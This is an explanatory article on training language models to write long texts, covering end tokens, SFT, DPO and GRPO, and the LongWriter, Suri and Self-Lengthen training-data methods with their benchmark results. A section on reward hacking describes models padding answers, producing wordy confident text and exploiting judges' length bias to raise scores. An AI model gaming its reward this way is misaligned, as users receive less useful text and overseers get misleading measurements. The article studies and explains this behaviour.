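# Training language models to write long, coherent texts, and the trade-off between length and quality

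## How a language model learns to write and when to stop

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each small piece of text that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to answer requests. For a long time, these assistants handled short answers far better than long ones. With the usual training, a chat model stopped at about 2,000 words even when the user asked for 20,000. Researchers have since tried several ways to train models to write longer texts, but some of the results were padded, repetitive or incoherent. They want to know whether longer texts have to be worse. Answering that requires understanding how a model produces text, what makes it stop, and which numbers training increases.

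### One token at a time

The small pieces are tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a prompt, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product with one factor per token, which Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, write in this form:

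p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a model seen this way, as a rule for choosing the next token, is a policy.

An answer ends when the model generates the end-of-sequence token, or end token, which stands for no text. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the subject, fills every later position with a padding token that has no content. The model predicts when to stop in the same way it predicts text. At every position, it divides probability between the end token and all the tokens that would continue the text.

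Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* that writing a long text takes two abilities, producing the right content and ending in the right place, and that a model can have one without the other. They trained small networks on strings of nested brackets, some with an end token in the training data and some without, and then tested them on strings ten times longer. Networks trained without the end token closed brackets correctly far more often, scoring 0.86 to 0.98 against 0.60 to 0.68. The networks that had to predict the end were tracking their position in the string, and this tracking broke down beyond the lengths they had seen. In German-to-English translation, the advantage of training without the end token was much less consistent. These networks were older and far smaller than today's chat models, so the scores do not carry over,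 but the distinction between producing content and knowing where to end it still applies.

An answer can also end without an end token, because software limits its length. A developer can cap the number of tokens in an answer, and the software then cuts the text off at the cap, even in mid-sentence. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a documentation page for developers who use Claude, lists one code for an answer that the model completed naturally and another for an answer that filled the context window, the total amount of text the model can process at once. Developers should treat the second kind as truncated. Caps are now high. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a maximum output of 128,000 tokens for that model, released in September 2026, which is enough for a novel. A high cap allows a long answer but does not make one more likely. The 2,000-word ceiling arose because models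 ended their answers themselves, well short of any cap.

### Small probabilities over a long text

Suppose a model had the same chance p of emitting the end token after every sentence. Its texts would average 1/p sentences. A chance of 0.2% gives an average of 500 sentences, or 10,000 words at twenty words a sentence, while a chance of 1% gives 100 sentences, or 2,000 words. The two chances differ by less than one percentage point, and a reader comparing a page or two from each model would probably not notice the difference.

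Real models do not stop at a constant rate. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to predict how many tokens an answer would have. These probes are simple formulas that calculate a number from a model's internal activations. Before the model had written any tokens, the probe's error on ordinary language tasks was 0.57 to 0.88 of the error from always guessing the median length. Shifting one model's activations along the probe's direction could shorten its average answer to school mathematics problems from 227 tokens to 155 or lengthen it to 283. The direction can therefore control length, but the researchers note that this does not show that the unaltered model relies on it. The experiment also covered only short answers, because it discarded every answer that hit a cap of 1,024 tokens. For one model,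 this removed 31% to 37.5% of the answers on the dataset with the longest reasoning. It remains unknown how such an estimate behaves over 10,000 words.

A diffusion language model starts with a whole block of undetermined positions and refines them together over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes one that was asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After the first step, it had marked every position beyond the 55th as padding, though it had not yet settled the wording. The final answer had 50 tokens. Most systems that researchers have trained for long writing generate one token after another, and the length of a text is determined as they generate it.

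Longer texts also have more opportunities for error. If each paragraph has an independent 2% chance of containing a contradiction, a 50-paragraph text has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of containing none, compared with about 82% for a ten-paragraph text. To raise the 50-paragraph figure to 90%, the error rate per paragraph would have to fall tenfold, to about 0.2%. Independence is a doubtful assumption, and the true chances could be lower or higher. Later paragraphs have more earlier text to contradict, so the error rate may rise as the text grows. But errors may also cluster in a few texts, which would leave more texts free of them at the same average rate.

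### Training on examples

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. A model with only this training continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a question about the capital of France, which such a model might follow with more questions about capitals. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to imitate the answers token by token. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the sum of −log p over the tokens of the example answer, excluding the prompt, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token.

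Each example answer finishes with an end token, so SFT trains the model on where to stop as well as on what to write. In an exercise Lambert suggests, a pretrained model with one billion parameters at first rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred steps of SFT it gives concise answers that end cleanly. The loss has no separate setting for length. SFT on only short examples doesn't train a model to write 10,000 words before the end token, so the examples are a plausible cause of the 2,000-word ceiling.

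### Training on comparisons and scores

Imitation treats every example answer as equally right. To tell a model that one answer is better than another, developers use preference pairs: two answers to the same prompt, with a mark on the better one. The mark can come from a person or from an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares answers. The usual way to turn such marks into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that each answer has a hidden score r and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

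P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

With equal scores the chance is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of two makes it 88%.

A reward model is a language model that developers have trained on preference pairs to output this score. For each pair, its loss is −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ is the score of the preferred answer and r⁻ that of the rejected one. The loss falls as r⁺ rises relative to r⁻, regardless of which features of the answers produce the difference. If the longer answer was preferred in most pairs, length helps predict the preference, and the reward model can learn a length bias.

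Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy so that its own answers score higher. Left alone, this process can drag the policy into text unlike anything the reward model saw in training, where its scores mean little. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Training maximises the average of

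r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π is the policy, π₀ is the model it started from and β sets the price of moving away. Suppose that training has made some answer 1,000 times as probable as it was. The logarithm is then about 6.9, and with β at 0.04, the value Singhal and colleagues used, the answer pays a penalty of about 0.28 points. Text that the original model found very unlikely has to earn a high score to be worth producing.

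Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is dispensable. Their argument starts from the policy that would maximise the penalised reward exactly, which has a known form:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But one can solve the equation for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. Putting what remains into the loss of the reward model yields the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

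loss = −log σ( β · log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β · log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) )

At the start of training, π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Each step then pushes the probability of the preferred answer y⁺ up and that of the rejected answer y⁻ down, with the strongest push on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it can fall even while both answers become less probable, provided that the rejected one drops further.

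DPO works from a fixed collection of pairs. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, scores fresh answers as the policy changes. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard algorithm, needs a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces that network with an average. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*), a reward model or some other rule scores them, and each answer i receives an advantage:

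Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Four answers with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the tokens in answers with positive advantages more probable and the tokens in answers with negative advantages less probable. The KL penalty is a separate term in the loss.

When the reward arrives only at the end, this formula gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a pointless paragraph in a good essay is reinforced as much as the best one, and so is the end token. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards, so scores of 0.52, 0.54, 0.56 and 0.58 would produce the same four advantages as before. If the answers in a group are about equally good and differ mainly in length, even a slight effect of length on the reward can determine the whole update.

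### Reward hacking

All of these methods raise a score, called the reward, that is meant to measure what people want. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what it is meant to measure. Suppose a developer wants thorough reports and gives one point per hundred words. A 600-word report earns 6 points. Repeating its text under a new heading doubles the score to 12 without telling the reader anything new.

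Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a stand-in reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They proved that this condition is very hard to meet, because across all possible policies, including randomised ones, it holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking as occurring when the trained policy earns less true reward than the policy it started from. This is stricter than ordinary usage, which also counts a model that learns to pad its reports while leaving them just as useful as before.

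Lambert considers some of this unavoidable when the reward is a learned model, and says typical symptoms include wordy, confident answers that score well but don't help anyone. He reports a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of preference data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of the two models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that model's score no longer appeared on the other's. A KL penalty slows this process by keeping the policy close to the original model, but it doesn't correct a reward that favors the wrong behavior.

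### What "length-quality trade-off" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three different claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

The trade-off between length and quality can mean that long texts are harder to write well. The calculation with 50 paragraphs is a simple version of this claim. The claim is about the task itself, so it would hold even if nobody had trained the model for length and the judge made no mistakes. It predicts that quality falls as texts by the same model get longer. How far it falls would depend on the error rate, so better models could write longer texts before quality fell by the same amount, but it would still fall.

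A second meaning is that judges mistake length for quality. Lambert suggests that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who rate them quickly. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) treat wordiness after training as a case of a policy exploiting its reward. But a correlation between length and score does not prove that judges are making a mistake, because a longer answer may be more informative, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge. To tell whether judges prefer the length itself or the added information, researchers need comparisons in which the extra words add nothing or the answers are equally long.

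The third claim is that training a model for length takes effort away from improving quality. A policy under a KL penalty can move only so far from its starting point before the penalty outweighs the gain, and changes that make answers longer may use up some of that room. The claim can be tested by checking whether a model trained for length writes worse than its untrained counterpart at the same length. Lambert's examples from chat training are suggestive but mixed. The developers of Alibaba's Qwen models reported in 2023 that DPO improved human preference ratings but lowered benchmark results. Starling Beta, a 2024 chat model, also gave longer answers after preference training, yet it rose ten places in Arena, a ranking based on user votes. Neither case isolates length from the other changes made by training.

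If long texts are worse and the judge also overrates length, the two effects push its scores in opposite directions and can cancel out. A flat line on a chart of score against length could therefore come from a model that writes equally well at every length, or from one whose longer texts are worse but overrated.

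## LongWriter, trained on texts written one section at a time

In *LongWriter* (August 2024), Bai, Zhang and colleagues measured the ceiling of about 2,000 words, traced it to the training data and trained models that could write more than 10,000 words. Over 1% of the prompts in WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT, explicitly requested more than 2,000 words. The team came from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, the Chinese company that develops the GLM language models. Other researchers have since reused the team's benchmark and training texts.

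### What set the ceiling

To find out how much a model would write, Bai and colleagues built LongWrite-Ruler, a test with four instructions in English and four in Chinese. One instruction is to write an article on the history of the Roman Empire, and another is to write a novel about a teenage heroine. Each instruction comes with six requested lengths, from 1,000 to 30,000 words, which makes 48 prompts. The researchers tested eight models, four of them proprietary, and let the proprietary ones generate as many tokens as their providers allowed. All eight reached a maximum of around 2,000 words. When the requested length exceeded 10,000 words, the average output got shorter because the models refused more often.

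The researchers found no answers cut off by a token cap, but the cap probably affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could output at most 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words. *HelloBench* (Que, Duan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of long writing tasks, allowed it 8,192 tokens, and it wrote 5,471 words on average when asked for at least 8,000. In the same test, GPT-4o had a cap of 16,384 tokens but averaged fewer than 2,000 words at every requested length.

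Bai and colleagues suspected that the example answers used in SFT limited how much a model would write. From 180,000 chat examples, they made three training sets by removing every example with an answer longer than 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words, which left 72%, 98% and 99.9% of the examples. They then trained GLM-4-9B, a pretrained model with 9 billion parameters, on each set. The three resulting models wrote at most about 600, 900 and 1,800 words, even though the test included requests for up to 4,000.

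The amount of training data can hardly explain the last step, since the longest output doubled with only about 3,400 examples' difference between the second and third sets. The experiment is small, with three caps, one pretrained model and eight instructions at each length, but the pattern fits the idea that models learn where to stop from their examples. That would also explain why the ceiling is so common. Only about 0.1% of the original answers exceeded 2,000 words, and developers often train new models on the answers of existing ones, which passes the limit on.

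Stopping early was only part of the difficulty. In the conference version of *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set the probability of the end token to zero until the text reached the requested length. GLM-4-9B-chat, Zhipu's own chat version of the model, then kept repeating its answer or produced strings of identical words and emojis. Newman and colleagues had separated the ability to produce content from the ability to end it, and in this test the model produced no new content when it was kept from ending its answer.

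### Planning first, then writing in order

No available model could write long example answers in one go, so Bai and colleagues assembled them from short pieces. Their decomposition pipeline, AgentWrite, works with an ordinary chat model, and they used GPT-4o.

The model first turns the user's instruction into a plan with one line per paragraph. Each line states the paragraph's main point and a target of 200 to 1,000 words. Targets below 200 words made the text fragmented, and GPT-4o often fell short of targets above 1,000. The example plan, for a 30,000-word text on the Roman Empire, has 15 paragraphs of about 500 to 800 words each. Even at 1,000 words each, 15 paragraphs would total only 15,000 words, so a text can be too short because of its plan even if every paragraph meets its target.

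The pipeline then calls the model once for each line of the plan. Every call contains the original instruction, the whole plan, the paragraphs written so far, the next line of the plan, and a request to output only the new paragraph. Software joins the paragraphs at the end. With this procedure, the longest outputs of GPT-4o on LongWrite-Ruler grew from about 2,000 words to about 20,000. The procedure also requires more computation, because the model has to process the entire text again before each new paragraph.

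The researchers also tried a faster version that writes all the paragraphs in parallel. To compare the two versions, they needed to measure quality as well as length.

### The length score and the quality score

LongBench-Write, the benchmark that Bai and colleagues built for this purpose, has 120 writing requests, half in Chinese and half in English. Every request states a word count. The length score depends only on the requested length R and the actual length A:

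if A > R: length score = 100 · max(0, 1 − (A/R − 1) / 3)

if A ≤ R: length score = 100 · max(0, 1 − (R/A − 1) / 2)

Suppose a user requests 4,000 words. An answer of exactly 4,000 words scores 100. At 2,000 words, R/A is 2 and the score is 50. At 8,000 words, A/R is 2 and the score is 67, because the formula deducts more for half the requested length than for double. The score reaches zero at a third of the requested length or at four times it. A model that always stops at 2,000 words therefore scores 0 on every request for 6,000 words or more, as does a model that writes one sentence.

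GPT-4o judges quality by rating each text from 1 to 5 on relevance, accuracy, coherence, clarity, breadth and depth, and reading experience. The benchmark reports the average on a scale up to 100. GPT-4o is instructed to disregard the requested length, but length can still affect the score because a longer text has more room for the information that counts as breadth and depth.

Bai and colleagues compared the judge, GPT-4o, with four people who scored 480 outputs. The rank correlation was 0.51 between GPT-4o and the people, and 0.55 between the people themselves. GPT-4o therefore agreed with the people about as closely as they agreed with each other, but their own agreement was only moderate. The design also has a conflict of interest, because GPT-4o wrote the training texts, was tested on the benchmark and judged the results.

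On requests for more than 4,000 words, AgentWrite raised GPT-4o's length score from 5.6 to 86.8 and its quality score from 85.3 to 87.5. The parallel version scored slightly higher on length (87.3) but lower on quality (80.9). Coherence suffered most, averaging 88.5 over all 120 requests, compared with 93.3 for serial writing. The researchers used AgentWrite only for the 58 requests of 2,000 words or more and kept GPT-4o's ordinary answers for the rest, so the gap was about ten points on the texts that differed. A likely reason is that a parallel call doesn't include the neighbouring paragraphs, so the model can neither continue from them nor avoid explaining the same thing twice.

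The researchers also read the 58 long answers themselves. They rated 20 of GPT-4o's direct answers as poor, often because the model had written an outline instead of the text. With AgentWrite, the number fell to five. But the pipeline's texts seemed mechanical. Almost every paragraph ended with a summary or an outlook, and some repeated earlier material. The team then trained its models on these texts.

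### From the pipeline to a model

The training set, LongWriter-6k, has 6,000 instructions, half from GLM-4's own training data and half from WildChat. GPT-4o selected instructions that called for more than 2,000 words, and a manual check confirmed the choice in over 95% of cases. AgentWrite then wrote the answers, whose lengths are spread fairly evenly between 2,000 and 10,000 words. Fewer than 100 answers reach 20,000 words.

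Bai and colleagues mixed these examples with 180,000 general chat examples, so that long texts made up about 3% of the total. SFT on the mixture turned GLM-4-9B into LongWriter-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B into LongWriter-8B. Both models write a whole text in a single answer, without a pipeline. The team also tried training on answers that began with the plan. The overall length score rose from 78.6 to 80.9 and the quality score fell from 82.3 to 81.8, changes too small to show that an explicit plan helps.

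One detail of the training concerns how to average the loss. Take a batch with one answer of 200 tokens and one of 10,000, and let L₁ and L₂ be the sums of −log p over their tokens. There are two ways to combine them:

averaged by sequence: ½ · (L₁ / 200 + L₂ / 10,000)

averaged by token: (L₁ + L₂) / 10,200

In the first formula, each token in the short answer has a weight of 1/400 and each token in the long answer has a weight of 1/20,000, fifty times less. In the second, all tokens have the same weight, and the long answer supplies 98% of them. Only the long examples train a model to continue past 2,000 words, and averaging by sequence gives each of their tokens little weight.

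Some of the same researchers had earlier recommended the opposite. In *LongAlign*, Bai, Lv and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long documents and reported a 10% improvement from giving every sequence equal weight. For LongWriter, the team switched to averaging by token because averaging by sequence gave worse results on long outputs, though it published no figures for the difference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes how the same choice can lead one run to drift towards concise answers and an otherwise identical run towards rambling ones.

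LongWriter-9B was then trained with DPO. The model wrote four answers to each long writing instruction, and Bai and colleagues scored each answer by combining a quality rating, obtained with the method of Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, with the length score from LongBench-Write. They did not state the weights. In each preference pair, the highest-scoring answer was the preferred one, and one of the other three, picked at random, was the rejected one. Training ran for 250 steps on about 4,000 of these pairs and some 50,000 ordinary chat pairs.

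The length score peaks at the requested length, so these pairs did not reward longer answers in general. If the request was for 4,000 words, an answer of 4,400 words would score 97 on length, and an equally good answer of 8,000 words would score 67. Padding could still help when an answer would otherwise be too short.

The quality rating is a weaker part of the design. Hou and colleagues trained their reward model on 221,866 comparisons between answers that averaged 268 tokens. To reduce length bias, they grouped the pairs by difference in length and balanced each group so that the longer answer won as often as it lost. DPO with that reward model still lengthened the answers of a 32-billion-parameter chat model from 306 tokens to 411. If LongWriter's team used a reward model with similar training data, it rated texts dozens of times longer than the typical answer in that data.

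### Results by requested length

The table gives the length score and then the quality score for four ranges of requested word count. "General data only" is GLM-4-9B after SFT on the 180,000 chat examples, without LongWriter-6k. "Backtranslation" is the same model after SFT on those examples plus 6,000 long texts from another source.

| Requested words | GPT-4o | GLM-4-9B-chat | General data only | Backtranslation | LongWriter-9B | LongWriter-9B-DPO |
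|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 91.0 / 94.6 | 72.8 / 89.9 | 83.8 / 85.1 | 80.1 / 81.4 | 83.9 / 86.2 | 82.5 / 88.2 |
| 500–2,000 | 91.4 / 93.6 | 86.6 / 88.5 | 77.8 / 79.6 | 77.9 / 77.8 | 75.6 / 84.8 | 81.7 / 86.1 |
| 2,000–4,000 | 65.5 / 93.0 | 37.9 / 84.8 | 25.7 / 71.9 | 18.1 / 75.0 | 76.0 / 80.2 | 76.8 / 85.7 |
| 4,000–20,000 | 5.6 / 85.3 | 0.2 / 78.7 | 0 / 71.9 | 0 / 69.9 | 80.3 / 77.3 | 90.3 / 81.6 |

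On the longest requests, the model trained only on general data had a length score of 0, while LongWriter-9B, which was also trained on LongWriter-6k, scored 80.3. Those requests asked for 8,000 words on average, and LongWriter-9B wrote an average of 7,528. It still wrote short answers when asked, averaging 326 words on requests for fewer than 500, where the average requested length was 294. On LongWrite-Ruler, its maximum output was between 10,000 and 20,000 words, about the length at which examples became scarce in its training data.

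DPO raised both scores further. For requests of 2,000 to 4,000 words, it did so by shortening the answers from an average of 3,371 words to 2,972, closer to the requested average of 2,477. Some improvement in the length score was to be expected, because the training pairs rewarded answers that scored well on the same length formula that the benchmark uses.

The table shows less clearly whether the longer texts were worse. Every model in it gets its lowest quality score on the longest requests, including GPT-4o, whose answers to those requests averaged only about 1,550 words. A low score there can therefore mean that the answer is incomplete or the task is hard. Bai and colleagues consider GLM-4-9B-chat and LongWriter-9B-DPO the fairest pair to compare, since they share a pretrained model and all their training data except the AgentWrite texts and the data derived from them. The two models'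 overall quality scores are practically equal, at 85.5 and 85.4.

The totals are equal, but LongWriter-9B-DPO gained 7.3 points on breadth and depth and lost about three each on coherence, clarity and reading experience. Without breadth and depth, the average falls from 89.6 to 88.0. Quality fell from 82.6 to 76.1 in creative writing and from 91.3 to 86.9 in news reports, but rose in the other five categories, including academic writing and popular science. The researchers suspect that writing in segments suits technical subjects but breaks up a narrative. This is plausible, but the benchmark has only 31 creative requests and 13 news reports. *LongWriter-Zero*, which presents a later system trained without such examples, criticizes synthetic long texts more broadly as often incoherent and structurally monotonous.

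Four people also ranked the outputs of GPT-4o and the three LongWriter models. They preferred the DPO model to LongWriter-9B in 58% of cases and ranked it level with GPT-4o. If each request got one verdict, 58% is about 70 wins out of 120, which could still be chance. The tie with GPT-4o does not establish equal writing ability either, because on the longest requests the annotators were comparing full-length answers with much shorter ones.

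Some of LongWriter's success comes from imitating a stronger model. When Bai and colleagues ran AgentWrite with GLM-4-9B-chat in place of GPT-4o, the pipeline scored 55.8 on length for the longest requests. LongWriter-9B, a model of the same size trained on GPT-4o's texts, scored 80.3 without the pipeline, though its quality score was slightly lower.

Independent tests were less favourable. Que and colleagues asked models for texts long enough to explore a topic thoroughly, without specifying a word count. GPT-4o graded the texts against checklists, on a scale from −300 to 100 where any score above zero is acceptable. LongWriter-9B, before DPO, averaged 3,158 words and scored 8.33, while GLM-4-9B-chat averaged 1,212 words and scored 13.85.

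The average combines gains and losses. LongWriter-9B did better at writing stories, essays and screenplays from a prompt (34.53 against 21.15) and at continuing or rewriting stories. It did worse at answering open questions, where its answers averaged 2,679 words and the chat model's averaged 788. The biggest loss was in summarising, where the score fell from −5.38 to −35.01. Excess length is unlikely to explain that drop, because the summaries were only about 110 words longer. Training on writing tasks may have weakened the model's ability to work from a source. The gain on stories also seems to conflict with the decline in creative writing on LongBench-Write. Neither judge is precise enough to resolve this. In a check on summaries, the checklist method had a correlation of only 0.32 with human ratings, the highest of the ten methods compared.

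*LIFEBench* (2025), a benchmark for following length instructions, found a smaller difference. LongWriter-9B's average score across the benchmark's five quality ratings fell from 8.84 for requests of 1,024 words to 8.19 for requests of 8,192 words, while GLM-4-9B-chat's fell from 8.78 to 8.37.

### Why long examples were not enough

Bai and colleagues concluded that a model needs only training data with longer outputs to write at length. Their own backtranslation experiment contradicts this. They took 6,000 texts of 2,000 to 32,000 words from pretraining data and used another GLM model to select the better-written ones and generate an instruction for each. The resulting dataset matched LongWriter-6k in size and range of lengths. The model trained on it scored 0 for length on requests above 4,000 words, meaning that none of its 27 answers exceeded a third of the requested length. Between 2,000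 and 4,000 words it scored 18.1, below the 25.7 of the model trained without added long texts.

The experiment with capped answers is compatible with this result. It showed that removing long answers from the training data lowers the maximum length of a model's output, so a model needs long examples to write long texts, at least with this kind of training. Whether adding long examples raises that maximum depends on what the examples are like.

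The team offers two explanations: many of the texts came from web pages and had messy formatting, and the generated instructions did not resemble what users ask. The second seems more relevant to length, because the model could learn to write at length only after the unusual instructions and briefly after ordinary chat requests, which are the only kind in LongBench-Write. But the experiment changed the texts and the instructions together, so their effects can't be separated. The result also doesn't rule out backtranslation in general, since the model from *Suri* (2024), an earlier project that used the method, scored 22.6 for length on the longest requests.

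Another candidate is how closely the example answer matches the length its prompt requests. In *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) inspected LongWriter-6k and found that 70.9% of its prompts stated no length. Other examples missed the requested length by a wide margin. For instance, the answer to a request for a 50,000-word vampire romance had a length of 16,199. Some answers were refusals. The Alibaba researchers kept only examples with a stated length and a length score of at least 80, which left 666.

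They then trained chat models on both versions. Qwen2-7B-Instruct began with a length score of 48.9 and a quality score of 85.9. SFT on all 6,000 examples and an equal number of general ones raised its length score slightly, to 52.8, but lowered its quality score to 80.0. Training on the 666 examples alone gave 70.4 for length and 82.8 for quality, and adding about 13,000 general examples improved these scores to 75.6 and 83.4. GLM-4-9B-chat, trained on the same mixture, scored 77.4 and 82.3. This nearly matched LongWriter-9B's 78.6 and 82.3, with less than 4% as many training examples, counting repeats.

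The saving is smaller than it sounds, because Chen and colleagues started from models that had already been through chat training, whereas LongWriter-9B started from a pretrained model. The runs also differ in the number of passes through the data and the share of general examples, so the filter wasn't the only change. Still, the 666 examples were a subset of the 6,000, and discarding the rest didn't visibly harm the results. The unfiltered prompts may also help to explain LongWriter's long answers in *HelloBench*, because about 4,250 examples paired a prompt that stated no length with an answer that usually ran to thousands of words.

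### Predictability as evidence of coherence

A text made of separately written paragraphs could be a series of loosely related passages. To show that LongWriter's outputs were connected, Bai and colleagues had GLM-4-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the two pretrained models behind the LongWriter models, predict about 100 of these outputs, each longer than 8,192 tokens. At each position t they calculated the average loss up to that point:

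average loss at t = −(1/t) · Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁), summed over i = 1 to t

For both models, the average fell as t increased, which means later tokens were easier to predict than earlier ones. The researchers took this as a sign of long-range connections. If the twentieth paragraph builds on the third, a model should predict the twentieth better when the third is in its context.

Repetition has the same effect. Suppose the first half of a text has an average loss of 2.0 and the second half copies it, with a loss of 0.1. The average over the whole text then drops to 1.05, although the second half adds nothing new. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated the sentence "Answer is A" in the input of a 7-billion-parameter model. The probability of the final "A" rose from 0.03 to almost 1, which cuts the loss on that token from 3.5 to nearly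 zero. Even strings of random words became highly predictable after ten repeats. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) had described the same self-reinforcement in smaller models.

Other researchers have run into this problem with perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) found that perplexity did not track ratings of coherence, because highly repetitive answers could have low perplexity but make no sense. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a text made up of repetitions had one of the lowest perplexities among the samples.

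None of this proves that repetition produced LongWriter's falling curves. Ordinary prose also becomes more predictable once the topic, names and style are established, and Yan and colleagues found that the more often a word has appeared in a Wikipedia text, the more likely it is to recur. But repetition is a realistic alternative, because the AgentWrite texts restated earlier paragraphs and closed section after section with a summary, and Bai and colleagues observed awkward transitions and repeated patterns in LongWriter's outputs. *RangeSWA* (2026) therefore reports the share of repeated four-word sequences alongside perplexity. Another check would be to shuffle each text's paragraphs and measure again. If the shuffled text became easier to predict at the same rate, the curve would reflect shared vocabulary and repetition rather than the order of the argument.

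## Suri, Self-Lengthen and SuperWriter, three other ways to build long training texts

LongWriter was trained on texts that GPT-4o wrote section by section with the AgentWrite pipeline. Suri instead uses texts by human authors, Self-Lengthen has a small model expand its own answers, and SuperWriter records GPT-4o's planning and revisions along with the text it writes. A request for a 6,000-word history of Trieste, an Italian port city, would produce a very different training example under each method.

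### Suri: human texts with generated instructions

In backtranslation, a language model writes an instruction for an existing text, so only the prompt is synthetic. Chau Minh Pham, Simeng Sun and Mohit Iyyer applied this method to long texts in *Suri*. They sampled 20,000 English texts in equal parts from fan fiction, books and web pages, and cut them to between 2,048 and 5,024 words. They used half of them for training. GPT-4-turbo wrote an instruction for each text, with a main goal and about ten constraints on content or style. Human readers checked 30 pairs of instructions and texts and found that the texts fully met 87% of the constraints.

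To build a training example about the history of Trieste, this method needs a history that somebody has already written. The instruction might ask for an account that opens with the free port of 1719 and quotes merchants' letters, and the model would learn to produce the historian's prose. But the method would cut the text off at 5,024 words, perhaps in the middle of a chapter, so the dataset can't contain a 6,000-word example.

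Preference training usually needs two answers to one prompt, and people find it slow and difficult to compare texts of several thousand words. Pham's team instead paired one text with two instructions. GPT-4-turbo altered the constraints slightly so that the text no longer met them, for example by asking for a history that opens with the railway of 1857. The team then adapted an existing preference method, ORPO, into a version called I-ORPO:

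loss = SFT loss + 0.4 · ( −log σ( log( odds(y | x⁺) / odds(y | x⁻) ) ) )

where odds(y | x) = P(y | x) / (1 − P(y | x))

Here y is the text, x⁺ the correct instruction and x⁻ the altered one. If the odds of the text are the same under both instructions, the preference term (before multiplying by 0.4) is log 2, or about 0.69. If the odds are three times as high under the correct instruction, the term falls to about 0.29. Because both sides of the comparison contain the same text, the model can learn from it only that the text should depend on the instruction, not that longer answers are better or what good writing is.

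The researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with SFT alone and with I-ORPO. When prompted for 5,000 tokens, the original model wrote about 1,100 on average, the SFT version 4,800 and the I-ORPO version 5,100. On 30 test requests, the two trained models satisfied almost the same share of constraints (67% and 68%), but two annotators judged that the I-ORPO version handled them more coherently in 72% of comparisons. The loss may not be the only reason, because I-ORPO's training instructions had one constraint each, while those for SFT had varying numbers.

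Annotators noted that the SFT model's stories sometimes lacked an ending, which the researchers attribute to the shortened training texts. I-ORPO learned from the same texts, yet its stories had coherent endings, so the shortening can't be the whole explanation. Repetition also increased, with the share of outputs in which some five-word sequence appeared at least three times rising from 12% for the original model to 29% with SFT and 24% with I-ORPO. The fine-tuned models' outputs were more than four times as long, which gave them more chances to repeat a phrase, and the rate of repetition did not rise after the first 2,048 tokens. However, more passes through the training data made outputs longer and more repetitive, so the team stopped after two.

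### Self-Lengthen: a model expands its own answers

In *Language models can self-lengthen to generate long texts* (2024), Quan, Tang and colleagues at Alibaba built long training texts without using long human-written texts or a stronger model. They started with two copies of the same chat model. One, the Generator, answers a request, and the other, the Extender, makes the answer longer.

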